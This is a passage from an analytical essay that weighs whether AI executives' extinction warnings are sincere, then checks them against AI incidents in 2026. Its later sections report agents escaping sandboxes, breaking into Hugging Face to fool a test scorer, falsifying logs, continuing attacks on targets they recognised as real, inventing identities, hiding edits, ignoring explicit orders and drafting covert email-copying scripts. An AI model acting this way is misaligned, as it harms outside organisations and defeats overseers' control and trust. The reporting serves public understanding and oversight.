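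The argument about wages is also based more on analogy than on measurement. The March 2026 survey of executives found that AI had little effect on employment, but that doesn't settle the matter, because the threat of replacement can hold down wages even if no one loses a job. To test the argument, researchers would have to track pay in occupations where employers talk about replacing people with AI, and separate the effect of the talk from the effect of the software.

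## Were the warnings sincere, and does it matter?

The charge of deliberate exaggeration depends on what AI executives privately believe, which outsiders can only infer from what they say and do. An executive who warns of extinction while selling a chatbot may be advertising. That explanation is weaker if he gave the same warning before he had anything to sell, or if he repeats it to colleagues in private. It is weaker still if he makes sacrifices because of the danger he describes.

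### Before there was anything to sell

In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman published a blog post in which he ranked superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity. He was then running Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, and had no AI product to promote. In a passage quoted in If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, he compared the threat with an engineered virus, which he thought was more certain to appear but unlikely to kill everyone.

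Three months later Altman made a bomb comparison in a private email to Elon Musk, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman wrote that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and that the answer was almost certainly no. He thought it would therefore be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit to hold the technology for the world and start-up-style pay for the researchers if it worked.

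The email's privacy is weaker evidence of sincerity than usual because Altman was writing to a possible funder. Musk had already compared AI to nuclear weapons in public, so Altman knew which fears to appeal to, and Musk became one of OpenAI's main early donors. Critics can fairly say that the Manhattan Project comparison was part of a pitch from the beginning. But Altman was appealing to a man who already feared the technology, which is different from using fear to convince a customer that a product works.

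*If Anyone Builds It* is the companion website to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was warning about AI long before the frontier labs existed. They write that they told Altman and Musk, before OpenAI was founded, that starting it seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They also advised Dario Amodei, before he joined OpenAI, against his push to build ever larger models. All three future executives had therefore heard the case for extinction risk before they had a commercial reason to repeat it. But they ignored the advice, so the conversations are better evidence that they knew the argument than that they believed it.

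### What insiders report

Around the end of 2023, the journalist Garrison Lovely asked an anonymous employee of a leading AI company whether founders in the industry took the risk of extinction seriously. The employee claimed to have discussed the matter "with basically everyone relevant in very private settings" and said the concern was usually genuine.

Later accounts also suggest that the warnings were sincere. Jacob Coxon wrote in his resignation post of September 2026 that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to sound sensible, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on how people can supervise very capable AI, said that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes both men. Its reporters had talked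 to dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI over several months and found them increasingly frightened.

These reports are evidence against deliberate exaggeration. However, most of the witnesses share the fear, and a worried employee may mistake a manager's politeness for agreement.

In private, some executives have tried to quiet talk of AI's dangers. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014, hoping to persuade him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world by rushing into AI, evidently because he expected talk of danger to bring regulation. An executive can also believe in the danger without warning anybody about it. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has reportedly accepted in private that AI might replace humanity and called efforts to prevent this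 "sentimental nonsense".

### What people gave up

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to talk freely about the risks of AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, recalls that Hinton once thought general AI was decades away but had since shortened his estimate. Hinton was 75 and could have retired, so he gave up less than a younger scientist would have. But after he left, he had no employer whose products his warnings might promote.

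Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and policy at OpenAI, risked far more when he resigned in 2024. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although the shares made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the condition after journalists exposed it, and he kept his shares. His refusal is still strong evidence that he was sincere, because he expected to lose the money when he refused.

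Coxon also gave up money by leaving Anthropic when he did. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left after four months, and that employees have to stay for six before they own any shares. He would have owned his first shares in about early November, shortly before the company's stock began trading. He said he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". A commentary in Fortune (2026) agreed that giving up the shares protects him from the charge of preaching restraint while waiting for a fortune.

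Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, and these could rise in value if investors came to think AI all-powerful. But a wish to profit from them would not easily explain his actions, because he accused OpenAI, too, of gambling with people's lives, and the slowdown that many people demanded after his post would hurt its business.

It is harder to say what Evan Hubinger gave up, since he kept his job. In supporting Coxon, he wrote that Anthropic had no plan for making superintelligence safe and was not clearly on track to find one. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that people widely took his post, published weeks before the share sale, for either a terrible public relations mistake or calculated fear marketing.

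If the post was a mistake, Hubinger hurt his employer and probably himself. But any employee with shares gained from it if fear raises the share price. The post is therefore a costly signal only if warnings don't work as marketing, which the two sides dispute. Coxon's resignation doesn't have this problem, because he lost his Anthropic shares regardless of their price.

State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) doubts that Anthropic staged the episode. Companies preparing to sell shares follow strict rules about what they say in public, and their banks would not want headlines about a safety team with no plan. The episode also brought Anthropic political trouble. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that David Sacks demanded a pause in the share sale until someone had investigated Coxon's claims.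 If Anthropic had planned the warnings as advertising, it would have been taking a big risk with its share sale.

Coxon did plan the publicity. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports openly available models, notes in Interconnects that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with *The Wall Street Journal* before he posted. Lambert suspects that Coxon also asked AI safety groups to help spread the message. Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert still considers Coxon sincere, and thinks nobody involved expected the post to spread so widely. A press plan is not a sign of bad faith, because someone who believes that AI could kill everyone would want people to hear about it.

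Hinton, Kokotajlo and Coxon showed what they themselves believed, but the claim that the warnings are marketing is mostly about executives. Coxon's loss of his shares doesn't prove that his former bosses were sincere. The labs have also made sacrifices, such as pausing training and shelving models in 2026, but by then accidents had given them other reasons to stop.

### Altman's tone and Anthropic's pledge

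Altman's later, milder tone is evidence on the other side. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, when he addressed Congress in May 2023 he listed concerns such as privacy, children's safety and disinformation but left out the threat he had ranked first in 2015. He did tell the senators that the technology could go quite wrong, and he signed the extinction statement two weeks later. That November he told an interviewer that he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct" and that he expected the future to be great. When Fox News later asked him about AI taking over, he said people already cope with tools and institutions far more capable than any individual.

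He may have changed his mind as he watched millions of people use ChatGPT without disaster, or he may have found that frankness upset investors and regulators. A less flattering possibility is that he no longer needed fear to sell the technology.

Altman's statements in 2026 don't settle whether he was sincere. He complained about the industry's gloom in August and defended AI's benefits in October, but in between, he and other OpenAI leaders warned that AI was entering a frightening phase that would be hard to control. He may have changed his tone because the evidence about AI changed a great deal that year, or to suit his audience. His public remarks, whether reassuring or alarming, are therefore a poor guide to his beliefs.

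The evidence against Anthropic is that it abandoned a promise to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It made that unilateral commitment in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped it in February 2026, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) recalls. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

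A company that promises to pause gives up nothing until it has to keep the promise. Outsiders who had treated Anthropic's pledge as proof of sincerity were crediting it with a sacrifice it had not yet made, and the company withdrew the pledge as its models were becoming much more capable. The withdrawal is good evidence that Anthropic cared more about keeping up with its rivals than about keeping its word, but weaker evidence that the fear was fake. If the pledge had only been advertising, Anthropic could have left it in place and found excuses later. Its decision to accept bad publicity and withdraw the pledge suggests that somebody expected the pledge to constrain what the company did.

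Anthropic's defence, as Fortune (2026) describes it, is that no rival will act as responsibly, so the careful company has the best chance of making very powerful AI safe. Seymour criticised this reasoning in Jacobin. Anthropic made much the same argument to its shareholders. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company would admit outside evaluators on its own initiative but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

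A sincere executive could accept this reasoning and an insincere one could use it as an excuse, so outsiders can learn little about an executive's sincerity from a decision to race ahead. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared that it would in future. He also thought people in the industry could be too paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that this helped them justify pushing ahead. If he is right, they would be deceiving themselves, which is harder to detect than lying.

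### Why sincerity does not settle the danger

Yudkowsky and Soares think it is a mistake to focus on the motives behind the warnings. They deny that the warnings are just fear-mongering, but they also argue that corporate executives' schemes are not evidence of how smart machines would behave. Whether talking about the danger makes or loses money doesn't determine whether the danger is real. Philosophers call the error of judging a claim by its origin the genetic fallacy. Yudkowsky and Soares want people to ask instead whether anyone could build an AI that stays friendly after it surpasses human intelligence. They have a book to sell and an institute to fund, but by their own principle this doesn't count against their argument.

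They are right about arguments, which people can examine without trusting the person who makes them. But when outsiders have to take a witness's word, his motives matter, because they affect how likely he would be to say the same thing if it were false. Few people can check what Marks says about his senior colleagues, or judge a model that a company hasn't released. Axios called the September warnings impossible to validate, but also thought it reckless to ignore people who had seen the unreleased models.

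Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how a company's warning should change an outsider's estimate that its product is dangerous. The change depends on how often makers of dangerous products issue warnings compared with how often makers of harmless products do. Suppose there are 1,000 AI companies, of which 200 have a dangerous product. Before hearing from any of them, an outsider should put the chance that a given company's product is dangerous at 20 per cent. The numbers here and in the table are invented.

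| How companies behave | Warnings from the 200 with dangerous products | Warnings from the 800 with harmless products | Chance of danger after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| They warn equally often either way | 180 (90%) | 720 (90%) | 180 of 900, or 20% |
| They warn mainly when there is danger | 180 (90%) | 240 (30%) | 180 of 420, or 43% |
| They warn more when the product is harmless | 100 (50%) | 640 (80%) | 100 of 740, or 14% |

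If companies would warn whether or not their products were dangerous, their warnings are not evidence of either danger or safety, and the outsider who started at 20 per cent should stay there. Critics who say that the labs would talk about catastrophe in any case are describing this situation. If they are right, someone who hears a warning, decides that it is marketing and becomes less worried than before has made a mistake.

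A company's warning about its own product would be a reason to worry less only if companies with harmless products warned more often than companies with dangerous ones. That could happen if the makers of weak products used fear to seem important while the makers of dangerous ones kept quiet to avoid lawsuits. Critics would need evidence that this is happening, and a profit motive alone doesn't provide it. Anthropic had plenty to gain from attention in April 2026, but its warning about Claude Mythos was still largely accurate.

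By the same arithmetic, a sincere warning is evidence only if the speaker's opinion depends on the facts. If every employee of a lab honestly feared AI, but would fear it whatever the evidence showed, their warnings would be equally common in both worlds, and the answer would again be 20 per cent.

Sincere warnings can still be mistaken. State of AI describes Anthropic as a lab that deliberately recruits people who take extinction seriously. Lambert says that people at the frontier labs, and especially at Anthropic, work with "a religious energy" that distorts how they see technical progress. He thinks the chance of complete extinction is too low to be worth discussing, though he worries about disasters such as AI attacks on critical infrastructure. But he concedes that many of these insiders have repeatedly predicted AI's abilities correctly, and better than he could have. That record is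 some reason to listen to them, even if it doesn't show that they are right about what such systems would do.

Hinton's warning is more informative in this respect because he had expected general AI to take decades and changed his mind when he saw what the models could do. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI testing centre, likewise wrote in September that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk of losing control in the very near term. Hubinger considers the risk from current models low but worries about future ones that can improve themselves, a qualification most headlines left out.

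Counting the people who agree can be misleading. Using the figures in the second row of the table, one warning raises the chance of danger from 20 to 43 per cent. Three warnings from people who reached their opinions independently would raise it to 87 per cent, but if the second and third people were only repeating the first, it would stay at 43. Hubinger, Marks and their colleagues work in the same building and read the same papers, so their opinions are only partly independent. The same is true of the roughly 1,400 lab employees who had signed the July letter on pacing AI development by September.

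The size of the audience is even less informative, because repetition can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Lichtenberg points out that Jan Leike's very similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, compared with more than 100 million for Coxon's. He cites research by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it.

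A precise warning is worth more than a vague one because its author can be proved wrong. Anthropic made claims about particular software flaws, which other people could look for. When an interviewer pressed Coxon on how AI would end humanity, he mentioned a synthetic virus or a hacking spree against critical infrastructure, an answer GZERO Media found unclear. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, who takes cyberattacks and disinformation seriously, said he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills everyone. Amodei took a greater risk of being proved wrong in September. Boston 25 News reports that he warned AI might be able, within six to twelve months, to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. He still said "could", but by the autumn of 2027 people will be able to judge whether he was close.

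### What remains of the two positions

The evidence about private beliefs counts most strongly against the claim that executives know the danger is smaller than they say. That claim is now hard to defend about Anthropic's safety researchers, and fairly hard about Amodei. It could still be true of Altman, whose early fear was probably genuine but whose later statements have often suited his company.

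The view that sincere warnings still sell AI is much stronger. Newcomer and Dotan (2026) go further in *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark*, arguing that Anthropic's message is good marketing precisely because the company means it. They think its support for regulation and openness to criticism help it hire and keep the best researchers, who matter more to its finances than almost anything else. Coxon, for example, joined Anthropic for its reputation on safety. An employee like that would probably notice if the concern were an act.

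Profit can also affect what sincere people believe. The GZERO Media article argues that some AI leaders exaggerate real risks strategically and others do so subconsciously. People whose careers depend on AI being the most important technology in history have a reason to believe that its dangers are historic too. If defenders of the labs prove that an executive believes his own warnings, they have answered the accusation of lying, but he could still be wrong.

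Some politicians have tried to avoid the question of motive. Darren Jones, a former British Treasury minister, noted in a letter to world leaders that the debate ranged from fears about the end of humanity to claims of "marketing hype", and concluded that governments had to step in either way, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. But the two possibilities call for different measures. If the warnings were only hype, governments might need to protect investors from misleading claims, but they would have little reason to negotiate the treaty on superintelligence that Jones wants. The case for a treaty depends on what AI systems can do and have done.

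## Have events borne the warnings out?

AI leaders warned that models would gain dangerous abilities, that people would misuse those abilities, that models would act outside their instructions, and that the result could be destruction on the scale of nuclear war, or human extinction. Events can confirm some of these claims without confirming the others. By December 2026 there was good evidence of dangerous abilities and of models exceeding their instructions, weaker evidence of misuse, and no example of destruction on anything like that scale.

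| Claim | Record to December 2026 | Evidence from outside the companies | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models would gain dangerous abilities | AI agents found unknown software flaws and broke into a real company. In a biology laboratory, models from 2025 gave beginners no clear help | Strong on hacking, from the victim's own disclosures and a government's tests | Confirmed for hacking, unproven for biology |
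| People would misuse them | Anthropic says that states used its models for attacks and surveillance | Weak, because outsiders mostly rely on what the companies disclose | Largely confirmed, extent unknown |
| Models would act outside their instructions | Agents attacked outsiders, invented identities and tampered with records, mostly during tests | Strong, because a government body and outside researchers read the agents' logs | Confirmed in tests, frequency elsewhere unknown |
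| The result could be nuclear-scale destruction or extinction | No known incident came close | None | Not borne out, but the record is too short to refute it |

### Seven hundred agents at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July 2026 it announced that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions. The company did not know whose agent it was and had reported the attack to law enforcement. Five days later OpenAI said that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

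The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which gives an agent a piece of software with a known vulnerability. To pass, the agent has to exploit the vulnerability and retrieve a hidden string of data. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and ran them in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, without internet access. But the agents could download software through an internal service called Artifactory. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents used this service to leave messages for one another and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet.

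OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' logs. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

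Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they did not need Hugging Face to find the answers. But they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that an automatic scorer would also check whether they had used the intended vulnerability. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI had not included the check in its version of the test, so the break-in could not have improved their results.

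The agents got in by combining previously unknown flaws with login details that users had accidentally exposed. They ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took credentials and a limited amount of private data. This is better evidence of dangerous ability than a benchmark score, because the target was a working company that had not agreed to take part.

In the reasoning they wrote out as they worked, some agents described the attack as out of bounds. One wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

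Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that intelligent systems would try to survive has held up less well. In the summary of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) describes agents recruiting "sacrificial" volunteers, which deliberately ended their own runs so that the rest could learn about the scorer. Ending a run doesn't delete the model, so an agent that does this gives up much less than a person who dies. Some agents did collect access and credentials that had no direct use in their own tasks, as people who fear power-seeking AI would expect, but they did it to help the group cheat.

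OpenAI had made trouble more likely by running the models without the safeguards that customers' versions have. It later found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could cut the rate of attacks on infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Many of the tasks may also have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's own report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary customer's chatbot would do something similar, though it does show what the underlying models can do without those safeguards.

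### Badly configured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs.

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment. The models treated the real computers they came across as part of the exercise and attacked them with basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords.

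The three models behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on. It gained access to a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Early in its reasoning, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The third, an unreleased research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

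Anthropic calls the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It thinks they happened mostly because people set up the tests badly, and it saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. That is a fair account of how the models reached real companies, but it doesn't explain well why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising where it was.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to see the most the models could do. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in July with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

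Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not fully independent, because some agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one of the maintainers to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

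Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior". The metaphor fits because a genie in a story may grant a wish by means the person would never have chosen. Such behavior doesn't require a machine that hates people or wants to live. AISI says the agent lied as a by-product of pursuing the task.

Critics can fairly say that the testers were partly responsible for this behavior. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and an error in some of the prompts made the task look impossible by legitimate means. But in other runs, agents had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly and still went beyond it. People will also misconfigure systems outside laboratories, so if a model is safe only when everyone sets it up correctly, its makers have reason to warn about it.

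### Disclosures since October

More incidents came to light in the autumn, some of them months old. On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police and exploited a flaw in a state website to obtain data without paying. According to *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026), the agents had also submitted a federal form after being told not to. Submitting the form did far less damage than the break-in at Hugging Face, but it is clearer evidence of a model exceeding its instructions, because the agents disobeyed an explicit order.

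Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* adds two cases from earlier in the year. In May, a Google Gemini model escaped a badly configured sandbox and broke into three companies' systems by guessing passwords and using exposed credentials. In June, an OpenAI agent accessed an Australian government portal for health insurance statistics.

In October the research company Trajectory Labs asked agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. On 20 October about 40 of them began probing the live website of Epoch AI, the organisation behind the mathematics test, for administrators' credentials and private records. *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian-language article from AndreyEx, reports that when the researchers gave the agents a local copy of the site,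 some noticed the substitution and got back to the real server. Agents also posed as staff.

Trajectory Labs said it used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm which model was involved. Because of the instructions, this is weak evidence of how an agent behaves when its user would accept that a task can't be done, but it is better evidence of what a careless or very demanding user might cause an agent to do.

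On 18 November OpenAI disclosed a less dramatic case. An agent whose context had been reset wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but it never ran them. OpenAI suspected, but was not certain, that the behaviour came from training meant to protect models against hidden malicious instructions, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

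### Hacking, misuse and biology

On 1 September OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest rating for hacking ability, "Critical", which it had never given a model before. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model as "Critical" if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

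Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

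OpenAI made this judgement about its own product, and the rating can work as an advertisement as well as a warning. The company offers security specialists access to Astra's advanced hacking skills through a programme called Daybreak Blue, and they can judge those skills by the rating. However, OpenAI says it is reporting the two new flaws to the software's maintainers, who can check whether the flaws are real. The break-in at Hugging Face also makes the claim more plausible, because less capable models had already attacked a real company.

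Evidence that people misuse AI also comes mainly from the companies. GZERO Media lists recent disclosures by Anthropic, which makes Claude: Iran used Claude to attack American ships, China used it to watch the persecuted Uyghur minority, and military researchers tried to use it to create biological weapons. These cases confirm that dangerous people want the technology and can get it, but not how much it helped them, since Iran attacked ships and China watched the Uyghurs long before they had Claude.

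Hong and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much AI helps in a biology laboratory. In the summer of 2025 they randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic material. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core series of tasks, the study's main measure, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

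This is the best evidence against the claim that AI already lets a beginner make a biological weapon. A written test can show that a model knows the theory, but people in a laboratory also have to keep cells alive and handle tiny amounts of liquid. But so few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a real benefit, and the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The trial also tested only beginners and the models of mid-2025. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with the much stronger models of 2026, or with trained biologists, who might gain more from the same advice.

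### What OpenAI held back

OpenAI slowed some of its work after the break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The pause applied only to the latest models intended for release, and smaller training runs went ahead under stricter controls. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It began releasing Astra on 3 September, two days after rating it Critical.

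In late September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to an agent that had bypassed a network filter during training and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. On 28 September Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set for it.

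Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model, meaning the one most likely to behave as intended. In a test based on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to break into the surrounding systems 56 per cent of the time, while Astra never did. The trouble with GPT-6.1 suggests that a new version can misbehave even if the previous one tested well.

These decisions look more costly than withholding GPT-2 in 2019, when OpenAI had no revenue to lose. This time it had a flagship product to sell and rivals who could overtake it. OpenAI says the new security work brought "great cost and delays", and that monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as what it monitors, but it hasn't given a total cost. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI took the incidents seriously, though we can infer little from them about what its executives believed years before.

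### Who found out

OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it. Someone at OpenAI had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who later dealt with the problem did not understand what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs. In September Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident the company had not disclosed (MacDonald, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, 2026).

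This record does not look much like a publicity campaign. A company advertising its power would have had little reason to reveal that it had overlooked its own agents for weeks, or to let a news agency break one of the stories. Once the news was out, OpenAI could still present it in a flattering way, as it did in its August account, which calls the models "powerful, persistent, and collaborative".

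The findings that depend least on the companies come from AISI, Hugging Face, Reuters and Epoch AI. The investigation by METR and Redwood was less independent, because OpenAI set the scope and could remove any non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company, accepted no payment, and used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. Because there was so much text to read, they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also admit worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, though they stand by their conclusions.

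METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. Companies now decide most of this for themselves. Manifold Security, which has an interest in the subject because it sells protection against AI agents, counted 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, half of the disclosures took 70 days or more to appear, and only 12 per cent named the exact model and version.

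Such gaps weaken both sides' arguments, because critics can't check whether a company has exaggerated an incident and safety advocates can't tell how many incidents companies haven't disclosed.

### How far from a bomb?

Safety advocates think events are bearing out their long-standing forecast that capable models would cheat, deceive people and gain access they did not need. Their opponents had dismissed chatbots as mere text generators. OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". In November the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, and that they could easily spread from computer networks to financial markets.

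A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. By that standard, OpenAI temporarily lost control in July. The agents had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters by the time the company noticed unusual activity on 19 July and began stopping them. Nothing suggests that they resisted.

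In the most alarming interpretation, agents that gain control of a company's computers through that access might keep copies of themselves running unnoticed, disable the tools that look for them and interfere with the training of later models. As people handed more work to those models, the agents' influence would grow until it was hard to remove. The July agents did test ways of falsifying their own logs, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators examined contained fake commands or results. But these were small experiments aimed at the automatic scorer, and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. For a takeover, agents would need a different aim and would have to pursue it for much longer.

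In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport draws the opposite lesson from the same events. He compares OpenAI's experiments to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one wins a navigation contest. He blames recklessness, and expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". The comparison is a good one, but recklessness doesn't rule out danger. The cars would be a menace only because they could drive, and a weak model could not have broken into Hugging Face, however careless OpenAI was with it.

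Newport's stronger argument is that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, and that making language models bigger won't be enough. The incidents of 2026 don't refute this, since none required abilities beyond those of a large team of skilled hackers. Ball thinks the real dispute is over how the industry has framed the question rather than over probabilities. Incidents can't settle that dispute either, but they give people outside the industry something to discuss besides insiders' estimates.

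Ian Bremmer, the political scientist who founded GZERO Media, takes a position between the two, agreeing with most of the AI leaders' warnings but not with the extreme outcome. He expects crises caused by rogue AI and by people who use AI for harm, and accepts that some could kill people. But he thinks they will fall well short of ending civilisation, and that they should lead to "anxiety and regulation—not bunkers". He wants an independent international body to manage AI's risks, much as central banks manage risks to the financial system.

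The damage so far supports him. The atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed tens of thousands of people, while the agents at Hugging Face took credentials and some private data. AISI found no real-world harm from its agents' actions, and the worst of Anthropic's three incidents exposed several hundred rows of a database. A false murder tip could seriously harm an innocent person, but that harm would be far smaller than the destruction of a city.

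The absence of a catastrophe in 2026 is very weak evidence against extinction risk. Spread evenly over ten years, Evan Hubinger's minimum estimate of 10 per cent comes to about 1 per cent a year, so even on his view the chance of surviving any one year was about 99 per cent. Someone who began 2026 thinking Hubinger's view and zero risk equally likely should have ended it giving his view a 49.7 per cent chance, down from 50.

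The incidents also do little to settle the disagreement between Hubinger and Bremmer. Both would expect capable agents to break into companies and would expect people to use AI for attacks. None of the incidents involved what worries Hubinger most, a model improving itself without human direction.
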